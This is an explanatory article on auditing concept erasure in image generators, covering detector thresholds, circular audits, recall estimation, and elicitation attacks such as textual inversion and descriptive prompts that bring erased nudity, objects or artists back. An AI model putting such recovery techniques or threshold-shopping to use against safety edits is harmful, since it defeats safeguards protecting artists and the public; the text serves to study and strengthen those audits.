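# Using automated judges to certify that a model has forgotten something

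## What it means to certify forgetting with a detector

Unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer shows some chosen knowledge or ability. Developers do it to language models that have absorbed private facts or copyrighted books, and to image generators that can draw nudity, imitate living artists or reproduce a celebrity's face. In image generators it is usually called concept erasure. Retraining a large model without the unwanted material is too expensive for most purposes, so developers edit the finished model and then have to show that the edit worked. Usually they collect a few hundred or a few thousand outputs from the edited model and run them through a detector, which is any automatic scorer that decides whether an output contains the concept. If the detector rarely finds the concept, they count it as forgotten.

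In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran a typical test of this kind. They edited Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly released image generator, so that it would stop drawing French horns. They then generated 500 images with the original model and 500 with the edited one, using the prompt "an image of a French horn" for both. Their detector, the standard image classifier ResNet-50, counted an image as a French horn if that was its top prediction. The flag rate, which is the share of outputs in which the detector reports the concept, was 99.6% for the original model and 0.4% (two images) for the edited one.

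Of the ten objects tested, French horn had the lowest flag rate after the edit. Church only fell from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the edit removed the crosses from the pictures but left the building. Cassette player fell to a similarly low rate as French horn, 0.6%, but it started at only 15.6%. Either the original model seldom drew a recognisable cassette player or the classifier seldom recognised one, and either way the drop is much weaker evidence of forgetting.

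The procedure has changed little since. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) still uses ResNet-50's top prediction to check for four objects, and other detectors for nudity, artistic style and everything else.

### From prompt to image

A text-to-image diffusion model first uses a text encoder to turn the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers. Similar things have embeddings that are close together. *Zero-shot Image-to-Image Translation* (2023) describes how Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a family of paired image and text encoders that many detectors also use.

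The picture begins as random noise. A denoising network estimates the noise in the current state, the sampler subtracts a little of it, and the cycle repeats, typically for 25 to 50 steps. Stable Diffusion runs these steps on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

Words enter the denoising network through cross-attention layers. Two matrices turn each word's embedding c into a key, W_k c, and a value, W_v c. Each region of the unfinished image has a query vector and takes in the values of the words whose keys match that query. This is how "horn" affects one part of the image and "table" another.

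The last ingredient is guidance. At every step the network makes two noise estimates for the current state z, one with the prompt, ε(z, c), and one without, ε(z). The sampler then uses

ε(z) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

where the scale s is often 7.5. The bracket is the difference that the prompt makes, and a scale above 1 exaggerates it, which gives images that follow the prompt closely.

Erasure methods interfere at different points in this process. ESD, the method behind the French horn test, fine-tunes the network. A frozen copy of the original model supplies both noise estimates, and training pushes the edited model's estimate for the unwanted prompt towards

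ε(z) − η · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

This is the guidance formula with its sign reversed, so the word "horn" now steers the model away from horns. ESD needs only the name of the concept and 1,000 training updates. The ESD-x variant changes only the cross-attention layers, so it acts mainly when the prompt names the concept. ESD-u, the variant used in the horn test, changes the other layers and acts more broadly.

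UCE skips training altogether. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, solve directly for new cross-attention matrices. The new matrix W should send each unwanted concept's embedding c_i to where the old matrix sent some substitute c_i*, and should leave a list of protected concepts c_j alone. So W minimises

Σ ‖W c_i − W_old c_i*‖² + Σ ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

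which has an exact solution that takes under a minute to compute. To erase the painter Kelly McKernan, for instance, the edit sends her name to where "art" used to go. On the ten-object test UCE reached 0.0% for French horn and averaged 2.6%, against 12.6% for ESD-u.

SLD intervenes while the image is being generated. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) adds a third noise estimate for a text that describes the unwanted content, and subtracts its influence from the guidance wherever the prompt would move the image toward that content. Researchers test SLD alongside the other methods, although it isn't strictly unlearning, because the model's weights don't change and anyone who has them can leave out the extra step.

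With a language model, the prompt is a question or the opening of a passage, and the detector checks the output text for the fact or wording that should have been removed. The target can't always be traced to identifiable training data. Gandikota and colleagues point out that machine unlearning traditionally aims to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on particular data, whereas nudity or an artist's style comes from a large and unknown part of the training set. Language models present both problems, since a novel is an identifiable text but a fact about a person may appear in thousands of documents that nobody has listed.

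### Three claims inside one word

A developer who says that a model has "forgotten" French horns could mean one of three things. The weakest is that horns don't appear in response to ordinary prompts. A stronger claim is that they stay absent under elicitation, a deliberate search for inputs or internal states that make the edited model show the concept again. The third is equivalence, meaning that the edited model behaves like one that never learned about horns.

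Even absence under ordinary prompts depends heavily on which prompts count as ordinary. In *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, Zhu (2026) tested SLD's erasure of nudity on two prompt sets. On 931 prompts from a standard benchmark, most of which hint at sexual content without naming it, the flag rate was 14.1%. On plain requests such as "a photo of a nude person", it was 85.5%, close to the 88.2% for the model without erasure. (Zhu used one strength setting and Schramowski and colleagues offer four, so the SLD results apply only to that setting.) Describing a concept can also bring it back when naming it fails. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) brought back erased dogs with a sentence about a loyal companion with a wagging tail. That sentence could count as an ordinary prompt or as mild elicitation. If a certificate lists its prompts, readers can see what was tested without having to settle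 that question.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, tested whether they could still elicit ten objects and three art styles from seven edited versions of Stable Diffusion. One of their searches, textual inversion, optimises an artificial word embedding to make the edited model draw the concept. The table gives average flag rates for four of the erasure methods. The last, gradient ascent, trains the model directly to make the concept less likely.

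| Method | Concept named in prompt | After textual inversion | Unrelated concepts still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

These four models are nearly the same in the first column, but the search separates them completely. Searches that use no words can do this too. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an ESD model that produced a recognisable Van Gogh style for 2% of prompts naming the painter, but 60% of the time under a text-free probe.

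A fair objection is that a search with enough freedom might put the concept into the model instead of finding it there. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) concede in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* that this may be true of their own method, which injects directions taken from the original model's internal activity. The edited model may be building the target out of what the probe supplies. The gradient-ascent row partly answers the objection, because the same textual inversion recovered almost nothing from that model and so doesn't succeed against every model. But that model had also lost much of its ability to draw unrelated things. A high flag rate under elicitation therefore refutes the claim that the concept is absent under elicitation, but it doesn't settle where the knowledge came from.

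Testing for equivalence requires a reference model trained from the start without the material. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, built such references for small image classifiers. One edited classifier scored 0% on the forgotten class and 99% on the rest, a perfect result by the usual standard. But on a scale where 1 means identical internal representations, its representations of the forgotten images scored 0.52 against the references, compared with 0.80 for a freshly retrained model and 0.58 for the original model before unlearning. The edit corrected the outputs but moved the internal representations further from those of a model that never saw the class. These numbers don't carry over to generators, but the same mismatch could occur in them.

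Equivalence to a model trained without a concept also does not imply that the concept is absent. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered explicit images out of its training data, but Gandikota and colleagues still counted 417 images with exposed body parts from 4,703 benchmark prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Their ESD edit of version 1.4 produced 134. Version 2.0 is a poor reference model because the filter may have missed some explicit images, but the comparison shows that an edited model can display less of a concept than one whose developers tried to keep it out of training. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the certificate is for equivalence or absence.

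A detector's flag rate on ordinary prompts is evidence only about whether the targeted content is absent under those prompts. Running the same detector on the outputs of a search gives evidence about whether the content can be elicited, but only as far as the search went. A flag rate is evidence about equivalence to a reference model only when compared with that model's own rate, and even then it misses internal differences like those Yong and colleagues measured.

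### When the detector is wrong

All of this assumes that the detector is right about each image. It sometimes isn't, and it can be wrong in two ways. Suppose an edited model produces 1,000 images, of which 100 really do contain a French horn:

| | Detector flags it | Detector does not |
|---|---|---|
| Horn present (100) | 20 | 80 |
| No horn (900) | 9 | 891 |

A table like this is a confusion matrix. Recall is the share of outputs truly containing the concept that the detector flags, here 20 of 100, or 20%. Specificity is the share of outputs truly free of the concept that the detector leaves unflagged, here 891 of 900, or 99%. The flag rate is 29 in 1,000, or 2.9%, while the truth is 10%. If p stands for the true share of outputs with the concept, then

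flag rate = p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The detector's flag rate can differ from the true share of images with horns, because missed horns lower it and false alarms raise it. Even if a model never drew a horn, the detector would flag about 1% of its images.

In the opening case, the detector flagged two of 500 images, so at most two were false alarms, but that count doesn't show how many horns it missed. Its 99.6% on the original model suggests that it recognises that model's horns very well, but it may do worse on the edited model's. After the horn edit, its accuracy on the nine other objects fell from 75.8% to 49.4%, and Gandikota and colleagues noticed visible distortions in them. Similar distortions could make the detector miss horns that the edited model still draws.

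False alarms matter more when the flag rate is low but above zero. Zhu measured a 1.4% nudity rate for RECE, a repeated form of the UCE edit, then recalculated it assuming that the detector had a recall of 90% to 98% and a specificity of 95% to 99%. The corrected rate was between 0% and 0.45%, so detector errors could account for most or possibly all of the apparent leak. Zhu did not measure those recall and specificity ranges, but Xiang and colleagues found that the same detector, NudeNet, flagged censored or non-explicit pictures so often that they replaced it for their nudity results.

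### Circularity

An audit can also be circular, meaning that its detector shaped the edit or depends on the same representation as the edit. A low flag rate is then weak evidence of forgetting, because the edit may have removed just the features the detector responds to and left others that a person would recognise at once.

To erase Taylor Swift from a model, Xiang and colleagues used a celebrity detector to find her face in the source images, swapped in synthetic faces, and trained the model on the resulting pairs. They then used the same detector to check whether the edited model still drew her. For nudity, they avoided this overlap by using NudeNet to mark where clothing should go in the training images and a different system to score the results. The Swift result may well be correct, but it is harder to rely on because any peculiarity in how the detector identifies her face could have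 entered both the training data and the score.

Dependence through a shared representation is harder to notice than deliberate reuse of the detector, because it can arise unintentionally. UCE computes its edit from CLIP text embeddings, and a detector built on CLIP compares images with text embeddings from the same family. The French horn test avoids both problems, because ESD trained on the original model's own noise estimates, without ResNet-50, and ResNet-50 does not use CLIP. The doubts about that test concern its single prompt and its unmeasured recall.

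### Certified unlearning is something else

The word "certified" already has a technical meaning in this field. Certified unlearning is a mathematical guarantee about training data, and no detector comes into it. Let A be a training procedure, D the training data, M the part to delete and U the unlearning procedure. As *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) states the definition, U is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set T of possible models,

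Pr[U(A(D), M) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D without M) ∈ T] + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. With δ at zero and ε at 0.1, no outcome is more than about 10.5% likelier after unlearning than after honest retraining, or the reverse. With both at zero the two are statistically identical, which researchers call exact unlearning. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) spells out that the word refers to this closeness and "not to passing a particular empirical audit".

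The guarantee is a form of the equivalence claim, and is much stronger than any claim a sample of images can support. But it requires a list of the data to delete, and no such list exists for a concept such as nudity. It also doesn't ensure that the model forgets the concept. If a thousand photographs of French horns are deleted under a perfect guarantee, a model that learned horns from the photographs still in its training set will continue to draw them.

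## How classifiers, embeddings and model judges reach a verdict

A detector uses a neural network to turn each image into numbers or a written answer, then applies a rule to convert that output into yes or no. Researchers mostly use the same few networks but write their own rules, and changing the rule can change an edited model's result from fail to pass on the same images.

### Body parts and thresholds

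NudeNet, the usual detector for nudity, looks for exposed parts of the body. For each image it returns a list of regions, each with a label such as "belly exposed" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The auditor decides which labels count as nudity and how high the score has to be. If L is the set of labels that count, s_ℓ(x) is the highest score for label ℓ in image x, and τ is the threshold, NudeNet flags x when

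max over ℓ in L of s_ℓ(x) > τ

One region above the threshold is therefore enough to flag an image. Lowering τ or adding labels can only add flagged images, so recall can't fall and specificity can't rise.

Papers differ on which labels they count as nudity and what threshold they use. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* counts nine labels, including feet, belly and armpits, at a threshold of 0.45. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, use the same nine at 0.6, so a bare foot can count as nudity in both papers. Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, use 0.7 and count only four labels: anus, female breast, and female and male genitalia. Their list excludes bare buttocks.

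Here are four images with invented scores, under the rules from those three papers:

| Image and invented scores | Nine labels, 0.45 | Nine labels, 0.6 | Four labels, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbather in shorts: feet 0.82, belly 0.66 | flagged | flagged | not flagged |
| Nude portrait: female breast 0.64 | flagged | flagged | not flagged |
| Weightlifter in a vest: armpits 0.52 | flagged | not flagged | not flagged |
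| Loosely painted nude: female breast 0.48 | flagged | not flagged | not flagged |
| Flag rate | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Most people would say two of the four show nudity. The middle rule gives the right share, 50%, but only because two errors cancel. It wrongly flags the sunbather and misses the painted nude.

Changing only the threshold has just as large an effect on real outputs. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) generated 4,703 images with each of several models edited to remove nudity and ran NudeNet on them at four thresholds. In the table, AGE is their method and AP is an earlier one from the same group.

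| Method | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 6.87% | 3.42% | 0.68% | 0.21% |
| ESD | 5.32% | 2.36% | 0.74% | 0.23% |
| AP | 3.64% | 1.70% | 0.40% | 0.06% |
| AGE | 5.06% | 1.53% | 0.32% | 0.04% |

Suppose a certificate requires a flag rate below 1%. On the same images, the UCE model fails at a threshold of 0.3 (about 323 flagged) and 0.5 (about 161), but passes at 0.7 (32) and 0.8 (10). Some of the 291 images flagged at 0.3 but not at 0.7 may be false alarms and others may be plain nudity, but the flag rates can't show how many there are of each.

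The threshold also affects which method looks best. ESD beats UCE at 0.5, but at 0.7 they differ by only about three images. At 0.3, AP has a lower rate than AGE, a difference of about 67 images, although Bui and colleagues describe AGE's lead as consistent across thresholds.

NudeNet can't report anything outside its body-part labels, or a sexual scene in which nobody is undressed, whatever settings the auditor chooses. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared image safety detectors against 11 categories of unsafe content, including violence, hate and self-harm, and matched NudeNet to only one, sexual content.

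### Fixed lists of labels

ResNet-50, the classifier behind the French horn test, gives every image a score s_i for each of the 1,000 labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A function called softmax turns the scores into confidences:

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The confidences add up to 1, so the more confidence the classifier assigns to "monastery", the less is left for "church". The usual rule, top-1, counts a concept as present if its label has the highest confidence. A top-5 rule counts it as present if its label is among the five highest.

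This helps to explain why ResNet-50 recognised a cassette player in only 15.6% of the original model's images in the test by Gandikota and colleagues. Bui and colleagues repeated the count on unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that "cassette player" was the classifier's first choice (top-1) in 5.4% of images but among its first five (top-5) in 96.6%. So nearly all the pictures looked something like a cassette player. ImageNet has a separate label for "tape player", which is an obvious rival for first place. An edit could bring the top-1 flag rate to zero by pushing "cassette player" into second place in the few images where it led, while the model went on drawing much the same machine.

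Top-5 has the opposite weakness. Bui and colleagues also gave the original model near-synonyms of its target concepts and recorded how often ResNet-50 found the target label:

| Prompt | Label sought | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| basilica | church | 32.5% | 100% |
| cassette deck | cassette player | 0% | 95% |
| Welsh springer spaniel | English springer | 2.5% | 72.5% |

A basilica is a church, so if those images show basilicas, top-1 misses two thirds of them. But Welsh and English springers are different breeds, so a top-5 rule would often flag a model for drawing a dog it is allowed to draw. Bui and colleagues chose top-5 as their main measure of whether a model could still draw something, because the classifier easily confuses one breed with another. When they erased five objects at once, the average flag rate for ESD was 4.5% at top-1 and 11.1% at top-5. For UCE it was zero under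 both rules, so the choice doesn't always matter.

Some concepts have no label: ImageNet has labels for more than a hundred dog breeds but none for dogs in general. An auditor could combine the breed labels or use another type of detector. The classifier also has no label for "none of these", so it ranks some label first even for an image of random static. Top-1 allows only one label per image, so it can miss a French horn at the edge of a crowded stage if the classifier ranks something in the middle higher.

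To detect artistic style, many researchers use a classifier with 129 labels, a vision transformer trained first on ImageNet and then on paintings from WikiArt, an online art collection. Xiang and colleagues count Van Gogh's style as present only if it is the classifier's top-ranked label. Kim and colleagues accept the top three in one of their adversarial tests, and *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* accepts the top ten. If the classifier ranked its labels at random, Van Gogh would come first for 0.8% of images and reach the top ten for 7.8%. The method ESD had a flag rate of 10% under the top-ten rule, not far above chance, while Xiang and colleagues reported 2% under the top-one rule. The two tests also used different prompts, and another method, RECE, scored almost the same in both (17% at top-ten and 18% at top-one), so the rule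 can't be the only reason for the gap.

A top-1 rule works badly for style because painters influence one another. Suppose that a classifier gives an image 0.31 for Cézanne, 0.29 for Van Gogh and 0.27 for Gauguin (invented numbers). The top-1 rule counts Van Gogh's style as absent, though a viewer might recognize it at once. The classifier also can't identify an artist who isn't among its labels. This is a serious gap because the people asking for erasure are often living illustrators rather than painters in museums.

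The GIPHY Celebrity Detector, which Xiang and colleagues used for Taylor Swift, works similarly, but it first finds a face and then ranks the identities it has labels for. They counted her as present only when her name ranked first. Such a detector can't identify a private person it has no label for, or a celebrity shown from behind.

### Distances between embeddings

CLIP avoids fixed labels, because it can compare an image with any text. It turns the image into an embedding u and the text into an embedding v, and measures the angle between them by their cosine similarity:

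cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96. A value of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

The simplest rule flags an image when its CLIP similarity to a text such as "a French horn" is above a threshold. But these similarities sit in a narrow band well below 1. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, images from unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an average similarity of 0.26 to the ordinary captions used to generate them. The average was 0.14 for SAeUron, an erasure method that had also wiped out unrelated content. Matching and ruined images therefore differ by only about 0.12 on average,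 and a threshold of 0.5 would flag almost nothing.

An auditor can avoid choosing an absolute threshold by comparing the image with two texts and taking the closer one. Li and colleagues use CLIP as a classifier to check for guns, churches and tench, a kind of fish. The auditor must then choose the alternative text, and that choice can change the verdict. An image of a toy pistol may be closer to "a gun" than to "a photo", but closer still to "a toy".

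Q16, a popular detector of offensive images, also makes a two-way comparison, but it uses artificial text embeddings instead of written texts. Its developers optimised one embedding to represent photographs that people had rated as morally positive and another to represent those rated as morally negative. Q16 assigns a new image to the group whose embedding it resembles more. Qu and colleagues matched "morally negative" to nine of their 11 categories, but not to sexual content. A flag from Q16 also doesn't indicate which of the nine categories applies. Researchers often run Q16 together with NudeNet and call an image unsafe if either flags it, which covers more kinds of content but includes the false alarms of both.

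Stable Diffusion comes with a safety checker that also uses CLIP. Qu and colleagues describe its list of 20 sensitive concepts, including "nude", "sex" and "porn". Each concept has a stored embedding and its own threshold, and the checker blocks an image if its similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold. The checker can't detect a French horn, a painter's style or anything else outside those concepts.

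Some papers use CLIP similarity without a threshold and report only the average. Bui and colleagues did this for five artists, including Kelly McKernan, because they knew of no reliable detector for artistic style. They generated 200 images per artist and compared them with the prompts. For the erased artists, the average similarity (multiplied by 100) was 22.4 for AGE and 21.6 for AP. An average doesn't show how many images still have the style. A model with 180 images scoring 21 and 20 scoring 31 would have the same average as a model with all 200 scoring 22, though a certifier would treat the two very differently.

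CLIP compresses the whole image into one embedding. So even with a good threshold, it can't show where in the image the concept is, and a small object in a busy scene may hardly change the score.

### Questions for a model judge

A model judge produces text from an image and a written question. It is the most flexible type of detector because the question can define almost any concept. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* uses one, Qwen2.5-VL, to answer yes or no on whether an image contains an apple, a cup, a sofa, a bicycle or a dog. The judge that Xiang and colleagues preferred to NudeNet builds on LlavaGuard, a vision-language model for image safety, and decides whether an image contains recognisable explicit nudity. A bare foot counts under the nine-label NudeNet rule but not under this definition, so the two detectors would give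 different verdicts on it even if neither made a mistake.

The wording of the question therefore shapes the verdict, as labels and thresholds do in other methods. Qu and colleagues tried three versions on GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI. The first asked it to classify the image as safe or unsafe, the second added definitions of unsafe content, and the third also told the model to forget its own definition. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed images and false alarms, was 0.61 for the plain question, 0.68 with definitions and 0.71 with the extra instruction.

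An audit also needs a way to turn the judge's text into a verdict. Qu and colleagues trained a smaller language model to sort the answers into safe, unsafe and uncertain. They counted a refusal to answer as unsafe, reasoning that the image must have triggered the judge's own safeguards, and assigned the uncertain answers (about 0.1%) at random. These choices could have had little effect on their results, but they could decide the outcome of an audit where the flag rate is itself near 0.1%.

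A rubric gives the judge more than two options. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) use four labels: SAFE, PARTIAL, FULL and NOTRELEVANT. They included the last because some edits damage a model so badly that it produces meaningless noise. They found that NudeNet and Q16 frequently classify this noise as safe, so a broken model can look like a successful edit when the judge has only two possible answers.

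The auditor still has to turn four labels into one rate. In another invented example, a judge labels 100 images as 70 SAFE, 5 PARTIAL, 5 FULL and 20 NOTRELEVANT. If only FULL counts, the flag rate is 5%. If PARTIAL counts too, it is 10%. If the auditor also leaves out the 20 irrelevant images, because they give no evidence about what the model draws when it works, the rate is 10 in 80, or 12.5%.

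A judge can also be asked to compare outputs, which produces a ranking instead of a flag rate. Kim and colleagues showed GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, images from four edited models side by side and told it to pick the best, judging first by removal of nudity, then by faithfulness to the original picture, and then by how natural the image looked. Their own method won 74% of 50 comparisons. But the judge had to pick one even if all four images still showed nudity, so the result can rank the methods without showing that any of them worked.

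A judge that only answers yes or no also gives the auditor no score to set a threshold on. The auditor can lower NudeNet's threshold when misses matter most, but making a yes-or-no judge stricter means rewriting the question and running every image again.

### What to fix before scoring

An auditor who chooses the rule after seeing the flag rates can, even unintentionally, choose one that the model passes. The auditor therefore needs to fix the settings below, and preferably publish them, before scoring any output from the edited model.

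| Detector | Settings to fix |
|---|---|
| Any | Exact version of the detector; image size; number of images per prompt; treatment of unusable images; highest flag rate that passes |
| NudeNet | Labels that count as nudity; threshold |
| Fixed-label classifier | Label or labels that stand for the concept; number of top places that count |
| CLIP and other embedding scorers | Encoder; exact texts or stored embeddings; threshold, or the alternatives for comparison |
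| Model judge | Full wording of the question or rubric; number of runs per image; treatment of refusals, unclear answers and partial matches |

The final rate also depends on whether the test counts images or prompts. Some tests generate several images for each prompt and count the prompt as a failure if the detector flags any of them. Suppose an edited model never draws the concept, but the detector has an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging each image. With one image per prompt, 2% of prompts fail, but with 30 images per prompt, about 45% do (1 − 0.98³⁰).

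Publishing the raw scores as well would let readers check how much the results depend on these choices. With NudeNet's full list of labels and confidences for every image, anyone can recalculate the flag rate for a different threshold or set of labels. Classifier confidences and CLIP similarities can be reused in the same way. A judge's answers to one question can't be converted into answers to another, so checking a different question requires the images and access to the same version of the judge, which may end if the judge is a commercial model and the company retires it.

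## Testing the detector on the edited model's own outputs

Fixing the detector's settings in advance stops an auditor from choosing a convenient rule, but it doesn't show how often the detector is right. Accuracy depends on the images as much as on the detector, and published figures usually come from ordinary photographs rather than the distorted images an edited model may produce. For example, *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin et al., 2026) shows images made after unlearning that get similar classifier predictions, although people see the concept more clearly in some than in others.

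An auditor therefore needs recall and specificity for the edited model's own images, and people have to supply the right answers.

### Labelling a sample

The auditor first defines the concept in writing and lists the prompts that the certificate will cover. The auditor then generates images with the edited model, runs the detector on them, and draws one random sample from the flagged images and another from the unflagged ones. Only the unflagged sample can reveal images where the detector missed the concept, and it needs to be large because such images may be rare.

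People then label every sampled image without seeing the detector's result, since someone who knows the detector found nothing may look less carefully. They also shouldn't know which model made each image. Mixing in some images from the original model helps to hide this and tests the labellers' attention, because most of those images should contain the concept.

The labellers need four possible answers: present, absent, unusable and can't tell. It helps to have several people label each image. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, had three experts label each of 8,015 images for nudity, violence and horror, and took the majority view. Images the labellers disagree on should be counted separately, because they show how much the result depends on how the concept is defined.

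If the auditor samples flagged and unflagged images at different rates, the counts need scaling before they give a recall. Suppose an edited model makes 2,000 images and the detector flags 40 of them. The labellers look at all 40, and at 400 of the other 1,960 (invented numbers):

| | Images | Labelled | Horns found | Estimated horns in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
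| Unflagged | 1,960 | 400 | 8 | 39 |

The detector caught 30 of about 69 horns, a recall of 43%. Without scaling, an auditor would divide 30 by 38 and wrongly report 79%. Specificity was 99.5%, because the detector flagged only 10 of about 1,931 horn-free images.

Even if the labellers had found no horns in the 400 unflagged images they checked, giving an estimated recall of 100%, the true recall could have been as low as 67%. At 95% confidence, finding none in 400 is consistent with up to about 15 horns among all 1,960 unflagged images.

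A successful edit makes recall harder to measure, because few of the edited model's images still contain the concept. If the labellers find none, recall is undefined, and the auditor should state in the certificate that it could not be measured. The auditor can get more examples by eliciting the concept, for instance with textual inversion. These images come from the edited model, so they are likely to share its distortions. They may still differ from the images it generates from plain prompts, so the auditor should report recall on them separately.

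An auditor who wants to use the labels to adjust the detector's threshold should first split them in half, then set the threshold on one half and measure recall and specificity on the other.

### When the image is broken

When a detector finds nothing, the image may not contain the concept, the detector may have missed it, or the image may be too damaged to show anything.

In *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) report a clear case of damage. They edited SDXL, a larger and later version of Stable Diffusion, to remove several objects at once, and used ResNet-50 to check for them. They measured general image quality on captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. Their measures included CLIP similarity between image and caption (multiplied by 100) and FID, a statistical distance between sets of generated and real images, where lower is better.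 AVCE is their own method.

| Model | Erased objects recognised | CLIP similarity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SDXL | 87.2% | 31.6 | 11.9 |
| ESD | 77.8% | 31.5 | 13.9 |
| AVCE | 8.2% | 30.6 | 14.9 |
| UCE | 0% | 22.3 | 37.4 |
| RECE | 0% | 22.2 | 35.7 |

UCE and RECE have the best scores in the first column, both zero. Deng and colleagues attribute these zeros to the collapse of the edited models, and the other two columns support that explanation. The researchers considered both models unusable and didn't run their attacks on either.

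The collapse came from these particular edits, and the same methods can work elsewhere. When Deng and colleagues used UCE to remove artistic styles from SDXL, the edited model's FID was a normal 14.1. In the earlier French horn test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, UCE also reached 0%, without a collapse. An auditor therefore has to check each edited model for damage, whatever the method's record.

A low flag rate can also come with less complete damage. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) reports two edits to the first layers of Stable Diffusion's text encoder. The milder one cut the nudity rate from 24.8% to 7.1%, and average CLIP similarity on unrelated captions fell from 0.310 to 0.273. The stronger one, which pushed the encoder's activity for the unwanted concept in random directions, cut the nudity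 rate to 0.75%, but similarity fell to 0.187. Anyone who saw only the nudity rates would prefer the stronger edit, although it spoiled much of what the model drew.

FID and CLIP similarity on unrelated captions detect general damage like this. They can miss damage that appears only when the prompt names the erased concept, because few of the captions mention it. Labellers can record that damage by answering "unusable". The certificate can then give three shares for the target prompts: concept present, concept absent and image unusable. Comparing the unusable share with the original model's share on the same prompts shows how much of it the edit caused.

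Damage from the edit might even raise the flag rate. Chen and colleagues used MACE, a method that combines a direct edit of the cross-attention layers with small trained add-ons, to remove horror from Stable Diffusion 1.4. In the version trained on 1,000 images, their detector flagged 15% more images for horror than before the edit on one set of prompts, and 32% more on another. The detector's questions covered "distorted face" and "exposed bone", so a model that draws people badly after the edit could set it off without drawing anything a person would call horror. This explanation is a guess, but labellers could test it by checking a sample of the flagged images.

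### Detectors before and after the edit

The best direct evidence that detectors do worse on edited models comes from the supplement to EMMA, the benchmark that brought back erased dogs by describing them. Wei and colleagues wanted a detector for everyday objects and compared three:

- ML-Decoder, a classifier that can give an image several labels from COCO's list of object types.
- ShareGPT4V, a model that writes a long caption, from which they extracted the COCO objects it mentioned.
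- CLIP, with every object counted as present if its similarity to the image was above 0.265.

They used MACE, UCE and ESD to erase four objects (bicycle, backpack, cat and fire hydrant). For each object and method, they picked 50 images at random and listed the objects in them by hand, which makes 600 images in all. They then compared each detector's list P with the human list T, using the Jaccard score:

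J = |P ∩ T| / |P ∪ T|

This is the number of labels on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It is 1 when the lists match exactly and 0 when they share no labels.

One of their examples is an image from a model that should have forgotten backpacks. The human list was person, handbag and backpack.

| Detector | Its list | Jaccard score | Found the backpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-Decoder | person, handbag, suitcase, backpack | 3/4 = 0.75 | yes |
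| ShareGPT4V | backpack, cell phone | 1/4 = 0.25 | yes |
| CLIP | handbag, suitcase, book, person | 2/5 = 0.40 | no |

CLIP outscores ShareGPT4V here, although it missed the one object the edit was supposed to remove. An audit that relied on CLIP would count the image as a success.

The average scores were:

| Detector | Original model | MACE | UCE | ESD | Average of the three edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
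| ML-Decoder | 0.970 | 0.681 | 0.653 | 0.698 | 0.678 |
| ShareGPT4V | 1.000 | 0.354 | 0.355 | 0.395 | 0.368 |
| CLIP | 0.965 | 0.488 | 0.515 | 0.519 | 0.507 |

All three detectors did far worse on the edited models, regardless of method. ShareGPT4V fell from first place to last, so an auditor who chose the detector with the best score on the original model would have picked the worst one for the edited models. Wei and colleagues chose ML-Decoder.

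The size of the drop is harder to interpret because the Jaccard score measures agreement about everything in the picture. A detector could find every remaining backpack and still score badly because it mixes up handbags and suitcases. The averages therefore don't measure recall for the erased object, and using 0.678 as the recall in a formula would be a mistake. Wei and colleagues could calculate that recall from the same 600 images by counting only the erased object in each.

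The prompts also differed. The original model got only prompts that named the object, while the edited models also got descriptions that avoided the name. In a separate check, human readers matched every description they saw for the object category to the right object. But a description may produce a busier or vaguer scene than a plain name, and that alone could lower a detector's score. Giving the original model the same descriptions would show how much of the drop comes from the edit.

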